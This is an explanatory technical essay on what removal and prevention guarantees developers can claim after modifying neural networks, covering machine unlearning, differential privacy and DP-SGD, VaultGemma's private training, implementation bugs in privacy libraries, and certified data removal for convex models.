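# What guarantees post-hoc modifications of neural networks can honestly claim

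## What a claim of removal or prevention says

A post-hoc modification of a neural network is any change that developers make to the network, or to the software around it, after its main training run. They may want to delete a customer's data at her request, remove dangerous knowledge, or stop the model from giving certain answers. They usually then claim that the change worked, based on a mathematical proof, a statistical test, a series of failed attempts to recover the material, or a record of the steps they took. Evidence that supports one such claim can be worthless for another, so it matters exactly what a developer means by "removed" or "prevented".

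### Why the effect of a record outlasts the record

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of them. The formula turns an input (an image, the opening of a sentence) into a prediction (a label, the next word). The loss is a number that measures how badly these predictions miss the right answers on the training examples. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, a computer takes a handful of examples, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss on them, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. After many steps, the developer keeps the weights and could delete every example, since the formula runs without them.

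For the same reason, when a company erases a customer's record from its storage, the model's weights don't change. The record influenced some of the training steps, and each of those steps changed the starting point of every later one. By the end of training, the record's effect is spread across the weights and mixed with the effects of all the other examples, so nobody can identify which weights hold it. Retraining from scratch without the record removes the effect, but for a large model this takes far too much computation to do at every request. Researchers therefore look for procedures that start from the trained weights and reach nearly the same result with less computation.

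### Data removal, capability removal and prevention

The forget set is the training examples to be removed, and the retain set is the rest. Data removal means undoing only the effect of training on the forget set. Capability removal means removing a whole skill, concept or body of knowledge, whatever examples taught it. Prevention means ensuring that a model does not produce a given output under a stated range of inputs or later changes, whether or not anything has been removed from the weights.

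Authors call all of these "unlearning", and proposals to narrow the term conflict. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for data removal and keeps "unlearning" for capability removal, while *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) keeps "machine unlearning" for data removal alone. When a company announces that it has "unlearned" something, a reader therefore can't tell from the word alone which of these it claims to have done.

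Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between data removal and capability removal with a drawing of circles, stars and other shapes, each standing for a training example. The forget set consists of two circles and a star. Perfect data removal yields a model that behaves like one trained on everything else. That model gets the star wrong because few other stars remain, but it still gets both circles right because several other circles remain. Capability removal aims for a model that never trained on any circle or star, and in the drawing that model fails on all of them and on nothing else. Correct answers about deleted examples therefore do not show that data removal failed.

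How far an example depends on its own presence is measurable in principle. A score due to Feldman, which Triantafillou and colleagues adopt, compares models trained with and without an example x that carries the label y:

mem(x) = Pr[a model trained with x predicts y] − Pr[a model trained without x predicts y]

A cat photograph mislabelled "chair" scores high, while an ordinary cat photograph scores near zero. No model would call the mislabelled cat a chair without having trained on that example. If the examples in a forget set score near zero and have little effect on other predictions, the correct way to remove them is to leave the model unchanged.

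Language models behave in the same way. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model could finish exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When stricter filters also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the 40% therefore seems to come from near-duplicates and overlapping fragments that the exact filter missed, and only a little from text that any competent model could guess, such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a repeat of the exact-copy test on a model of about one billion weights, which also completed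 a significant fraction of the passages. A forget set defined by exact text is therefore likely to be too narrow.

The opposite error is to conclude that data has been removed because the model no longer reproduces it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on mathematical reasoning copied from another company's system without permission, and later has to remove it. The model now declines to reproduce any of the copied solutions, yet it remains better at mathematics than it would have been without them. If a model retrained without the copied material would lack that skill, then data removal requires removing the skill too. Membership inference, which tests whether a given example was in a model's training data, can similarly miss a remaining capability. It may find no trace of the forget set in a model that still has the whole capability from other examples.

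Capability removal is harder to define. Triantafillou and colleagues compare the modified model with one trained without any of the examples that show the unwanted behaviour, but the developer typically has only some of those examples. They cite experiments on corrupted training data in which data-removal methods failed badly when the developer had found only part of the corruption. Their definition excludes general abilities such as detecting edges in images, for which there may be no natural set of examples to leave out. Someone must also decide, as a matter of policy, where a capability stops, because the training data can't be used to determine this. Yoon and colleagues ask, for example, whether removing help with bomb-making covers only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them.

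Prevention has the widest choice of tools. Developers can lower the probability of chosen outputs, scramble the network's internal activity on chosen topics, overwrite one fact with another, train the model to refuse, or put a filter in front of it without changing the weights. Prevention may be all most people need, since the harm comes from what users can get out of the system, and Yoon and colleagues largely accept this where outputs are the only concern. It is not enough when the law requires removing the data's influence, or when an adversary has the weights and can run them without the filter. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), which considers legal compliance, also distinguishes removing influence from suppressing outputs.

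### What a guarantee has to state

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. Such a promise is nearly impossible to assess, because it leaves open who is trying, with what help, and how sure the vendor is. A usable guarantee states at least these things:

- The thing removed or prevented: a listed forget set, a concept with stated limits, or a class of outputs.
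- The reference model, with which one compares the modified model. For data removal it is usually one retrained on the retain set.
- The threat model, meaning what an adversary knows, has access to and can spend. Someone typing into a chat window is a much weaker adversary than someone with the weights, a copy of the earlier version and a month of computing time.
- The size of the bound: how far the modified model may differ from the reference, or how large a range of inputs the guarantee covers.
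- The chance that the bound fails.
- The assumptions about the network, the data and the training procedure on which the proof or test depends.

Specialists would ask for more. Experts in *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of how to label differential privacy (a bound of this kind on the training procedure itself), named nine categories of information, including the unit of privacy and the mechanism. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) adds common pitfalls in turning the mathematics into working software.

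Reference models cause the most practical trouble, since a developer who could retrain would have little need for a shortcut. Yoon and colleagues suggest naming the best available stand-in, such as a smaller retraining study or the last version saved before training on the forget set, and stating what it does and does not approximate. That seems a fair compromise, though a comparison with a stand-in supports a weaker claim than a comparison with the reference model itself.

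### Reading ε and δ

For data removal, the standard way to state the size of the bound and its chance of failure comes from differential privacy. Training involves chance: random starting weights and a random order of examples mean that two runs on the same data end with different weights. One therefore has to compare two probability distributions. Let A be the weights that come out of the removal procedure, and B the weights that come out of training the reference model. A and B are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible results,

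Pr[A ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[B ∈ S] + δ

Pr[B ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the two distributions are identical and the removal is exact. The bound describes a procedure, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting one finished network. It still holds after any later computation on the result that does not use the private data again. In *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, Cyffers (2025) treats this property as essential for any measure of privacy. A bound on the weights therefore covers everything the model outputs, but a bound on outputs alone does not protect against someone who has the weights.

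To see what a value of ε permits, suppose that δ = 0 and an observer knows every training record except one. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses this worst-case adversary because bounds that hold against it also hold against anyone who knows less. The observer wants to know whether the developer used the remaining record and later removed it, or never used it. After seeing the model, the observer multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities of getting that model in the two cases, which is at most e^ε. Even odds can therefore rise to at most e^ε to 1, a confidence of e^ε/(1 + e^ε). More generally, a prior probability p can rise to at most e^ε·p/(1 − p + e^ε·p).

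| ε | e^ε | Highest confidence from a prior of 50% | Highest confidence from a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 1 the observer learns something but stays in real doubt. At ε = 8 the bound is compatible with near certainty.

An old survey technique illustrates a small ε. Each respondent flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails flips again to choose between yes and no. A respondent whose true answer is "yes" then says "yes" 75% of the time, and one whose true answer is "no" says "yes" 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, as Ted calculates in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*. Cyffers applies the same kind of scheme to a choice among 3,790 emoji, where the 75% chance of a truthful answer that people accepted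 in the two-answer survey corresponds to an ε of about 9.33. Because ε is an upper bound, a large value means that the proof no longer rules out a leak, not that one exists, and the developer needs other evidence.

In general, δ weights each bad outcome by how far it exceeds the limit, although people often describe it as the probability that something goes wrong. That description is exact for some procedures, such as one that retrains perfectly with probability 1 − δ and otherwise returns the original model unchanged. This procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0, which is why a sensible δ is tiny. The two quantities differ in an example from Ted's *The privacy loss random variable*, which adds bell-shaped noise to a count. Outcomes exceed the limit ε = ln 3 with probability 0.054, but δ is only about 0.011. Converting δ into a plain failure probability requires loosening both ε and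 δ. Sørensen and colleagues prove a formula by which an (ε, δ) bound with ε = 1 implies a limit of 1.1 that fails with probability at most about 14δ.

A single (ε, δ) pair can also make a guarantee look weaker than it is. The US Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the redistricting data of its 2020 census, which by itself places almost no limit on an attacker. The Bureau had converted this pair from a tighter kind of bound. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) found that the original bound is as strong as a pure ε of about 4.25 against an attacker who tolerates 1% false alarms. Such an attacker detects a true case at most about 70% of the time. They also point out that whoever reports a converted guarantee can choose a larger δ to get a smaller, more reassuring ε.

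### The shape of the loss

Many deletion proofs assume that the loss has properties, such as convexity, that the losses of deep networks do not have. A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, so every local minimum is a global one. A strongly convex loss curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction, so it has exactly one lowest point. Smoothness sets an upper limit on curvature, so the slope cannot change abruptly between nearby settings of the weights.

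The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the loss curves at a given point. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along particular directions. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) describes large eigenvalues as sharp, steep directions and small ones as flat. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downward, as on a ridge. A loss is strongly convex if no eigenvalue at any point falls below a fixed positive number λ, which is how *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) states the condition.

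The proofs depend on these assumptions. Removing one example from a strongly convex loss moves its minimum a short distance, and the Hessian gives a good estimate of the new location. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) assumes convexity to guarantee a unique minimum and smoothness so that this estimate makes sense, and leaves open whether either holds for transformers, the networks behind current language models. *Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* (2026) states that deep networks violate both strong convexity and global smoothness. Their loss has many minima, and retraining without a few examples may end at a different one.

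The Hessian's size is another problem. For a network with a billion weights, it has 10¹⁸ entries, so in practice people approximate it. Granziol and Juarev (2026) found a way to probe the true Hessian of language models with up to 100 billion weights in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*. They report that a common shortcut, which ignores curvature between separate blocks of weights, can produce errors as large as the quantity being estimated.

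## Differential privacy: a bound fixed during training

Differential privacy gives a bound that holds for deep networks whatever the shape of their loss. A developer builds it into training, before anyone has asked for a deletion. For any single record, the trained model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from one that the same procedure would produce without that record. This protection makes the model less accurate, and the bound weakens quickly when it has to cover the removal of many records together instead of one.

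### How private training works

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. A step of DP-SGD goes as follows:

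1. The computer draws a random batch, including each record independently with a small probability q. This is Poisson sampling.
2. It calculates a separate gradient g for each record in the batch and clips it. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the computer shrinks it to length C: clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).
3. It sums the clipped gradients and adds noise to every coordinate, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
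4. It divides the noisy sum by the batch size and moves the weights accordingly.

A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, keeps track of how much privacy all the steps have spent together.

Without clipping, a single odd record could have an enormous gradient. With it, adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, a quantity called the sensitivity. Adding bell-shaped noise in proportion to the sensitivity is the Gaussian mechanism. For ε up to 1, a standard theorem gives an amount of noise that is enough for one release that uses all the records:

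σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 4.8, so the noise on each coordinate is almost five times the most one record can contribute. Training still works because the sum of the gradients grows with the batch size, while the noise does not.

The simplest accounting rule adds up the ε of every step. After thousands of steps the total is too large to be useful, but it overstates the privacy loss for two reasons. First, an observer who averages T noisy versions of the same quantity reduces the noise only by a factor of √T, so the privacy loss grows more slowly than the number of steps. Second, each record takes part in few of the steps, and the observer doesn't know which. If a step is ε-private for the records in its batch, Poisson sampling at rate q makes it ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))-private for the whole dataset. For ε = 1 and q = 1%, that is 0.017. The accountant of 2016 used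 both effects and, according to *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), made it possible to prove ε below 10 for DP-SGD.

The proof holds even against an observer who knows every other record and also sees the noisy update at every step.

### Why convexity does not matter, and why timing does

*Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020) notes that many earlier proofs for private learning relied on convexity or smoothness. The proof for DP-SGD does not depend on where the loss is lowest. If we compare a training step from any weights θ with and without a record x, the two sums of gradients differ by at most C, because clipping enforces this limit for any loss. The noise hides that difference to a known degree, and the accountant combines the bounds over all the steps. The guarantee therefore holds however many minima the loss has, even if the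 developer stops early or the model learns nothing.

For the same reason, nobody can add the guarantee to a model after ordinary training. Without clipping and noise, a record may have moved the weights by any distance, and every later step started from the changed weights. Switching to DP-SGD for the last part of training limits only what the records contribute during that part.

One could instead add noise to the finished weights. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula. The developer shrinks the weight vector to a length of at most C₀. Two such vectors can be 2C₀ apart, and without a tighter bound on a record's effect, the noise has to cover that entire distance. Its standard deviation is C₀ · √(8 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this comes to 9.7C₀ on every weight, nearly ten times the maximum length of the whole vector.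 Koloskova and colleagues remark that the method "often performs poorly in practice", and a network with a billion weights would retain nothing useful. They propose spreading the noise over further training on the retain set instead, which protects only a named forget set, not every record.

### Private fine-tuning on a public model

Private training from random weights reduces accuracy so much that many researchers start from a model trained normally on public data and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on sensitive data. *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) shows how much this helps on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. The best private model trained from scratch reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while one first trained without privacy on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

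The ε in the second case covers only the fine-tuning data. The pretraining data get "absolutely no privacy", as Tramèr and colleagues put it. Private fine-tuning also doesn't remove anything the base model has memorized. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and then tested it on articles from its original training data. They found no significant difference between private and ordinary fine-tuning in what the model retained. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its letters with DP-SGD can honestly claim that the modification revealed little about any one letter, but not that the whole model is private.

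"Public" is also a poor description of much pretraining data. Tramèr and colleagues mention people who put their contact details on a research article so readers can ask about it, and people whose details someone else uploaded. Even ImageNet contains pictures of children. If a model trained on such material leaks it, the developer can only answer that this data was not in the set considered worth protecting. Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining on carefully curated sources, or on data whose owners have agreed to this use, though the benefit of pretraining currently seems to come mostly from very large uncurated collections.

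They also doubt that the accuracy figures carry over to sensitive tasks. Researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and fine-tune privately on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories that ImageNet already contains. Medical records resemble public web data much less. Ramesh and colleagues tested something closer to this case, using Wikipedia articles on AI topics that emerged after GPT-J's training data ended. They had the fine-tuned models write these articles and measured the share of factual claims that the real article supported. The share was 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The base model scored 32.9% without fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 the model had learned nothing measurable about the new topics.

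### From one record to a hundred

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record. To find out what it implies for k records, remove them one at a time. Let P₀ be the probability of some outcome when training uses all the data, P₁ the probability after removing one record, and so on up to P_k. Each step in this chain satisfies the one-record bound:

P₀ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ

P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₂ + δ

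Substituting the second line into the first gives P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · P₂ + δ(1 + e^ε). After k substitutions:

P₀ ≤ e^(kε) · P_k + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

The same argument works in the other direction. Under group privacy, the guarantee for a group of k records has ε grow to kε and δ grow by more than a factor of k. The table starts from ε = 0.1 for one record, which is a strong guarantee, and its confidence column omits δ.

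| Records removed | Total ε | Highest confidence from a prior of 50% | Factor by which δ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52% | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 73% | 16 |
| 30 | 3 | 95% | 181 |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% | about 209,000 |

For a hundred records, the observer's odds can change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If δ was 10⁻⁵ for one record, it is above 2 for a hundred, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The developer would have needed a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰ for one record to get one near 2 × 10⁻⁵ for a hundred. A hundred records with nearly the same gradient can shift the sum in a training step by 100C, while the noise is still scaled to C, so the growth is not just an artefact of a loose proof.

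Differential privacy can therefore cover only a limited number of deletion requests. After a single request, the developer can delete the record from storage and leave the model alone, because the model was already ε-close to one trained without that record. After k requests, the model is only guaranteed to be kε-close to one retrained without all k records. A developer who wants to keep the total at or below ε = 1 can train at ε = 0.1 per record and grant ten requests before having to retrain. Planning for a hundred requests means training at ε = 0.01 per record, which takes roughly ten times the noise.

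If the hundred records belong to a hundred different people, each person keeps the original protection. An observer who knows everything about the other 99 still learns little about the last one. But the developer can no longer claim that the model is close to one trained without the whole forget set, which matters when the records have something in common, such as coming from the same clinic or the same copyrighted book. Differential privacy also doesn't help with capability removal, because a model learns dangerous chemistry from thousands of documents and no useful ε covers a group that large.

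### VaultGemma

The best-known test of private training at scale is VaultGemma, a one-billion-weight language model that Google trained with DP-SGD from the first step and released in 2025. Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of a privately pretrained model in 2026, and no larger one seems to have replaced it. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

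Google trained the model on 13 trillion tokens, in 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. Based on these figures, a given sequence had roughly a 1-in-25,000 chance of entering any one batch and was used about four times in total. This infrequent use allowed the noise to be as low as σ = 0.61. The batches had to be huge because noise of this size on a billion weights adds up to a vector about 19,000 times as long as the clipping limit C, and the batch's signal has to stand out against it.

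The loss of performance is large:

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Google estimates that private training is roughly five years behind non-private training. Ramesh and colleagues also found that VaultGemma's generated articles were less factual than those of the non-private Gemma models. They think the noise flattens the model's predictions, so more of the probability goes to wrong answers.

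To test memorization, Google took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% edits. VaultGemma never did, while every non-private Gemma model did at a detectable rate. If the samples are independent, zero hits in a million puts the true rate below about three in a million with 95% confidence. The test covers only one way of prompting, and a weaker model may also memorize less for reasons unrelated to the noise. It still adds to the proof, which guarantees almost nothing for text that recurs in hundreds of sequences.

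With ε = 2, a developer could make a strong claim about the extraction of one-off secrets but only a weak one about membership inference. An observer who starts with even odds on whether a particular sequence was in the training data can reach 88% confidence. For extraction, consider a random ten-digit account number that appears in exactly one sequence. A model that never saw the number would produce it on a given attempt with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Training on that sequence can raise that probability to at most e² · 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than one in a billion.

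### What counts as one record

All these figures apply to a single sequence, not to a whole document or to all of one person's data. Google packed its training text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, so one sequence can hold several short documents or part of a long one. The training mixture also repeated some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For a short document with seven copies, group privacy gives ε = 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The limit for the account number rises to about 1 in 7,000 per attempt, and the guarantee no longer gives meaningful protection against membership inference. For someone whose blog fills 300 sequences, the formal ε is 600.

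In the 2023 draft of their guidelines, Near and colleagues illustrate the problem with a customer who buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes sold in October. A guarantee for each purchase hides whether she bought one more or one fewer, but not whether she bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, because those two datasets differ by far more than one purchase. Near and colleagues consider the choice of the unit of privacy more important in many ways than the value of ε, and they recommend protecting everything that one user contributed. A developer can do this by keeping at most k records per user and scaling up the noise by a factor of k.

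That works for a table with a column of customer numbers. It is much harder for text, because even a complete record of what each user wrote would miss what others wrote about them. One person's secret may appear in another person's email, for example. For such data, the draft warns that defining the unit "can be difficult or impossible", and *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide for practitioners, makes the same point about language models.

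Differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee for a fact that appears in many records than for a fact that appears in one. This is partly intentional, because a private model should learn what many people's data have in common. Ramesh and colleagues controlled how often a fact appeared in the fine-tuning data and found that it had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. With stricter values of ε, the models failed to learn facts even at much higher frequencies. Real leakage can therefore be well below what group privacy permits. But the training procedure cannot distinguish a capital city from a home address that appears on 200 web pages, and a person who asks for the address to be removed has no useful bound.

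### When the code does not match the proof

The proof covers the algorithm on paper, but its implementation can contain bugs. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb et al., 2026) examined 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and found 13 violations that weakened the stated guarantees. The tool used in the study runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record, with the same random numbers, and compares the program's internal behavior. The paper argues that most failures in practice come from the code around the noise generators rather than the generators themselves, through errors such as underestimated sensitivity, wrongly scaled noise, faulty privacy accounting, or the use of private data in steps that should not depend on it.

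Swapping two operations in DP-SGD can invalidate its privacy guarantee. DP-SGD should clip each gradient to a maximum norm C and then divide by the batch size |B|, so that one record can change the average by at most C/|B|. The programmer sets the noise to match this bound. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes a published method that accidentally divided first and clipped afterwards. In that order, a record with a very large gradient can change the result by as much as C, so with a batch of 1,000 the noise is up to 1,000 times too small. An audit, which tries to refute the claimed ε by attacking the training procedure, exposed the error.

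Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found a subtler problem in the division. The usual proof covers only the noisy sum and assumes that the division is harmless. But if the divisor depends on the size of the dataset, adding a record makes the divisor slightly larger and leaves slightly less noise in the result. The difference is undetectable in a single weight, but an observer who sees the noise on many weights can measure its level precisely, so the leak grows with the size of the network. In some settings, an adversary who misses half of the true cases has a false-alarm rate below 20%, although the reported guarantee implies a rate above 40%. Wang and colleagues measured leakage above the stated bound in four published methods, three of which use Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD. They could run audits this precise only on small datasets. When the divisor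 is the expected batch size, the problem disappears if the guarantee treats the size of the dataset as public. VaultGemma's accounting does this by comparing the real dataset with one in which a blank replaces the record.

The most common mismatch is in how the code draws batches. The accountant's favourable numbers assume Poisson sampling, which produces batches of varying size and needs random access to the entire dataset. Ordinary training software shuffles the data once per pass and cuts it into equal batches, which is faster. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) proved that shuffling can be substantially less private than Poisson sampling over several passes, and questioned the practice of training with shuffled batches while reporting the privacy figures for Poisson sampling.

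Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the gap by training small image models many times with and without a target record. With a reported ε of 1 and batches of 100, they measured a leakage of at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, they measured 0.96, which is consistent with the claim. At worst, the shuffled models leaked four times the stated ε. A careless variant, which forms the batches first and then shuffles only their order, had a measured leakage of 1.00 against a reported ε of 0.1. These gaps often appear only with small batches and a powerful adversary, but the guarantee is supposed to hold against every adversary, so it is false if even one can break it.

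Developers can avoid this error. Chua and colleagues also worked out a practical form of Poisson sampling that pads small batches and truncates large ones. Google used it for VaultGemma, where padding made up less than 2% of each batch. Developers can also use random allocation, which assigns each record to a random step in every pass. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) derives tight bounds for it and gives a counterexample showing why the same argument fails for plain shuffling. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) gives formulas for choosing how much noise to add in advance of training. Shuffling is still standard practice in deep learning, according to *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026), and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy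 Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale private implementations use it.

### How NIST reads such claims

Near and colleagues wrote their draft guidelines for people who have to judge a claim of differential privacy but can't check the proof. The draft arranges the questions as a pyramid. The value of ε is at the top, where a buyer sees it first, and the unit of privacy is just below. The lower levels are, in descending order, the correctness of the algorithm and its code, the threat model, security and access control, and how the organization collected the data. A failure at a lower level can undermine every level above it. For example, if someone steals the raw training data, the guarantee on the model no longer protects that data.

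The draft treats ε values up to 1 as strong protection in most cases. Its assessment of values from 1 to 20, where many real deployments fall, is much less certain because the protection there depends heavily on the situation. VaultGemma's ε of 2 is close to the strong-protection range, but it applies to a much weaker unit than the recommended one. Guarantees with the same ε but different units are not directly comparable, so a regulator who ranked models by ε alone could easily put them in the wrong order.

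The draft is cautious about neural networks, saying that private training works best for simple models and very large datasets. It also advises programmers to use existing libraries instead of writing their own, although Cebere and colleagues show that even a popular library may not be correct. NIST published the final version in March 2025, with more precise wording and sample code. Near and colleagues had presented the draft as a first step toward standards that would make certification possible, so a developer who follows the guidelines has answered the right questions but has not passed a certification test.

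## Deletion proofs that need a well-behaved loss

Differential privacy hides every record in advance, including the majority that nobody will ask to delete. In certified unlearning, the developer acts only after a deletion request. Once the forget set is known, a short calculation moves the weights close to those that retraining would have produced, and added noise hides the small remaining error. Because the noise only has to cover that error, it can be much weaker than in private training. This works well for models with a convex loss, but in a deep network the same calculation can leave the weights far from those of the retrained model.

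### One step towards the new minimum

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) studies linear models such as logistic regression, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. The training loss is the sum of the losses on n examples plus a penalty, (λn/2)‖w‖², that discourages large weights. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, with a curvature of at least λ per example. The method assumes that training has reached the loss's single minimum, w*.

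At w*, the gradients of all the examples cancel. Taking one example out upsets this balance and leaves a gradient of −Δ, where Δ is what the removed example and its share of the penalty had contributed. The new minimum lies somewhere down this slope. Newton's method estimates where by treating the loss as a quadratic bowl. If H is the Hessian of the loss on the retain set, measured at w*, the new weights are

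w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

With a single weight, this means dividing the slope by the curvature. If the loss is a squared error, the bowl really is quadratic, so the step lands exactly on the new minimum and the removal needs no noise. In logistic regression the curvature changes along the way, and the step misses slightly. The gradient of the retain loss at w⁻ measures the miss, since it would be zero at the true minimum. Guo and colleagues proved that for inputs of length at most 1, its length is no more than

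4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

C is the largest gradient any one example can have, and γ limits how quickly the curvature of an example's loss can change. For logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = 1/4. With a million examples and λ = 0.01, the remaining gradient is at most about 0.01. With λ = 0.001, this limit rises to 1, because a smaller λ makes the loss flatter and lets one example move its minimum much further.

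### Hiding the remainder

Even a tiny error can reveal a deleted record. Suppose only one training example uses a certain feature. Retraining without that example leaves the feature's weight at exactly zero, so a removal procedure that leaves the weight at 0.0001 reveals that the example was once in the data.

Guo and colleagues hide such traces by adding a random linear term b·w to the loss before training, with b drawn from a normal distribution. If the removal leaves a gradient u, the resulting weights exactly minimize the loss with b − u in place of b. An observer therefore can't tell a small error in the removal from a small difference in b. If the length of u never exceeds ε′, giving each coordinate of b a standard deviation of cε′/ε makes the result (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from retraining, with δ = 1.5 · e^(−c²/2). For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the standard deviation is about 4.4ε′.

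The proof therefore uses strong convexity twice, to limit how far the minimum can move and to ensure that each tilt leads to exactly one set of weights. The limit on changes in curvature keeps the quadratic estimate accurate, and convergence makes the gradients cancel at the start.

The errors of successive removals add up, and the noise chosen before training limits how much total error the guarantee can cover. The developer keeps a running total of the error bounds and retrains when it reaches that limit. Bounds calculated from the actual data were several orders of magnitude smaller than those from the worst-case formula, so using them allows many more removals before retraining. Unusual examples add more to the total. In a test on handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s were the hardest to remove.

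On a set of a million photographs of scenes, a model with ε = 1 supported more than 10,000 removals before retraining. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. The guarantee covered only the last layer, a linear classifier on top of a large network trained on public images. If that network is trained on private data instead, the developer can train it with differential privacy and add the ε from that training to the ε of the removal. Guo and colleagues list models with non-convex losses as unsupported.

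### Gradient steps and the secret copy

Inverting the Hessian of a model with d weights takes on the order of d³ operations. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) uses ordinary gradient descent instead. If the loss on each example is strongly convex, adding or deleting one record moves the minimum by at most 2C/(λn). Each step on the updated data then multiplies the distance to the new minimum by at most (L − λ)/(L + λ), where L is the upper limit on curvature. If L is ten times λ, twenty steps reduce the distance to less than 2% of its original value. The developer adds noise to the published weights to hide the remaining difference, and needs valid values for λ and L to calculate how much noise is enough.

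With this method, a developer can save computation by starting the next deletion from the weights before noise was added, but then has to store a secret copy of them that the guarantee does not cover. Starting from the published, noisy weights avoids this but takes more steps. Neel and colleagues also consider an observer who kept the version from before the deletion. The usual definition compares the modified model only with a retrained one, so it does not limit what this observer could learn by comparing the versions before and after. Their method adds fresh noise to every version, so two successive versions together still satisfy differential privacy with 2ε and 2δ. Guo and colleagues' method adds noise only during training and lacks this property.

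### How many records a model can lose

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) defines deletion capacity as the largest number of records that can be deleted, when chosen as unfavourably as possible, while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best achievable. Even retraining has a limited deletion capacity. If the task is to estimate how often a fair coin lands heads, and everyone who reported heads asks for deletion, no method can get the right answer from the remaining records.

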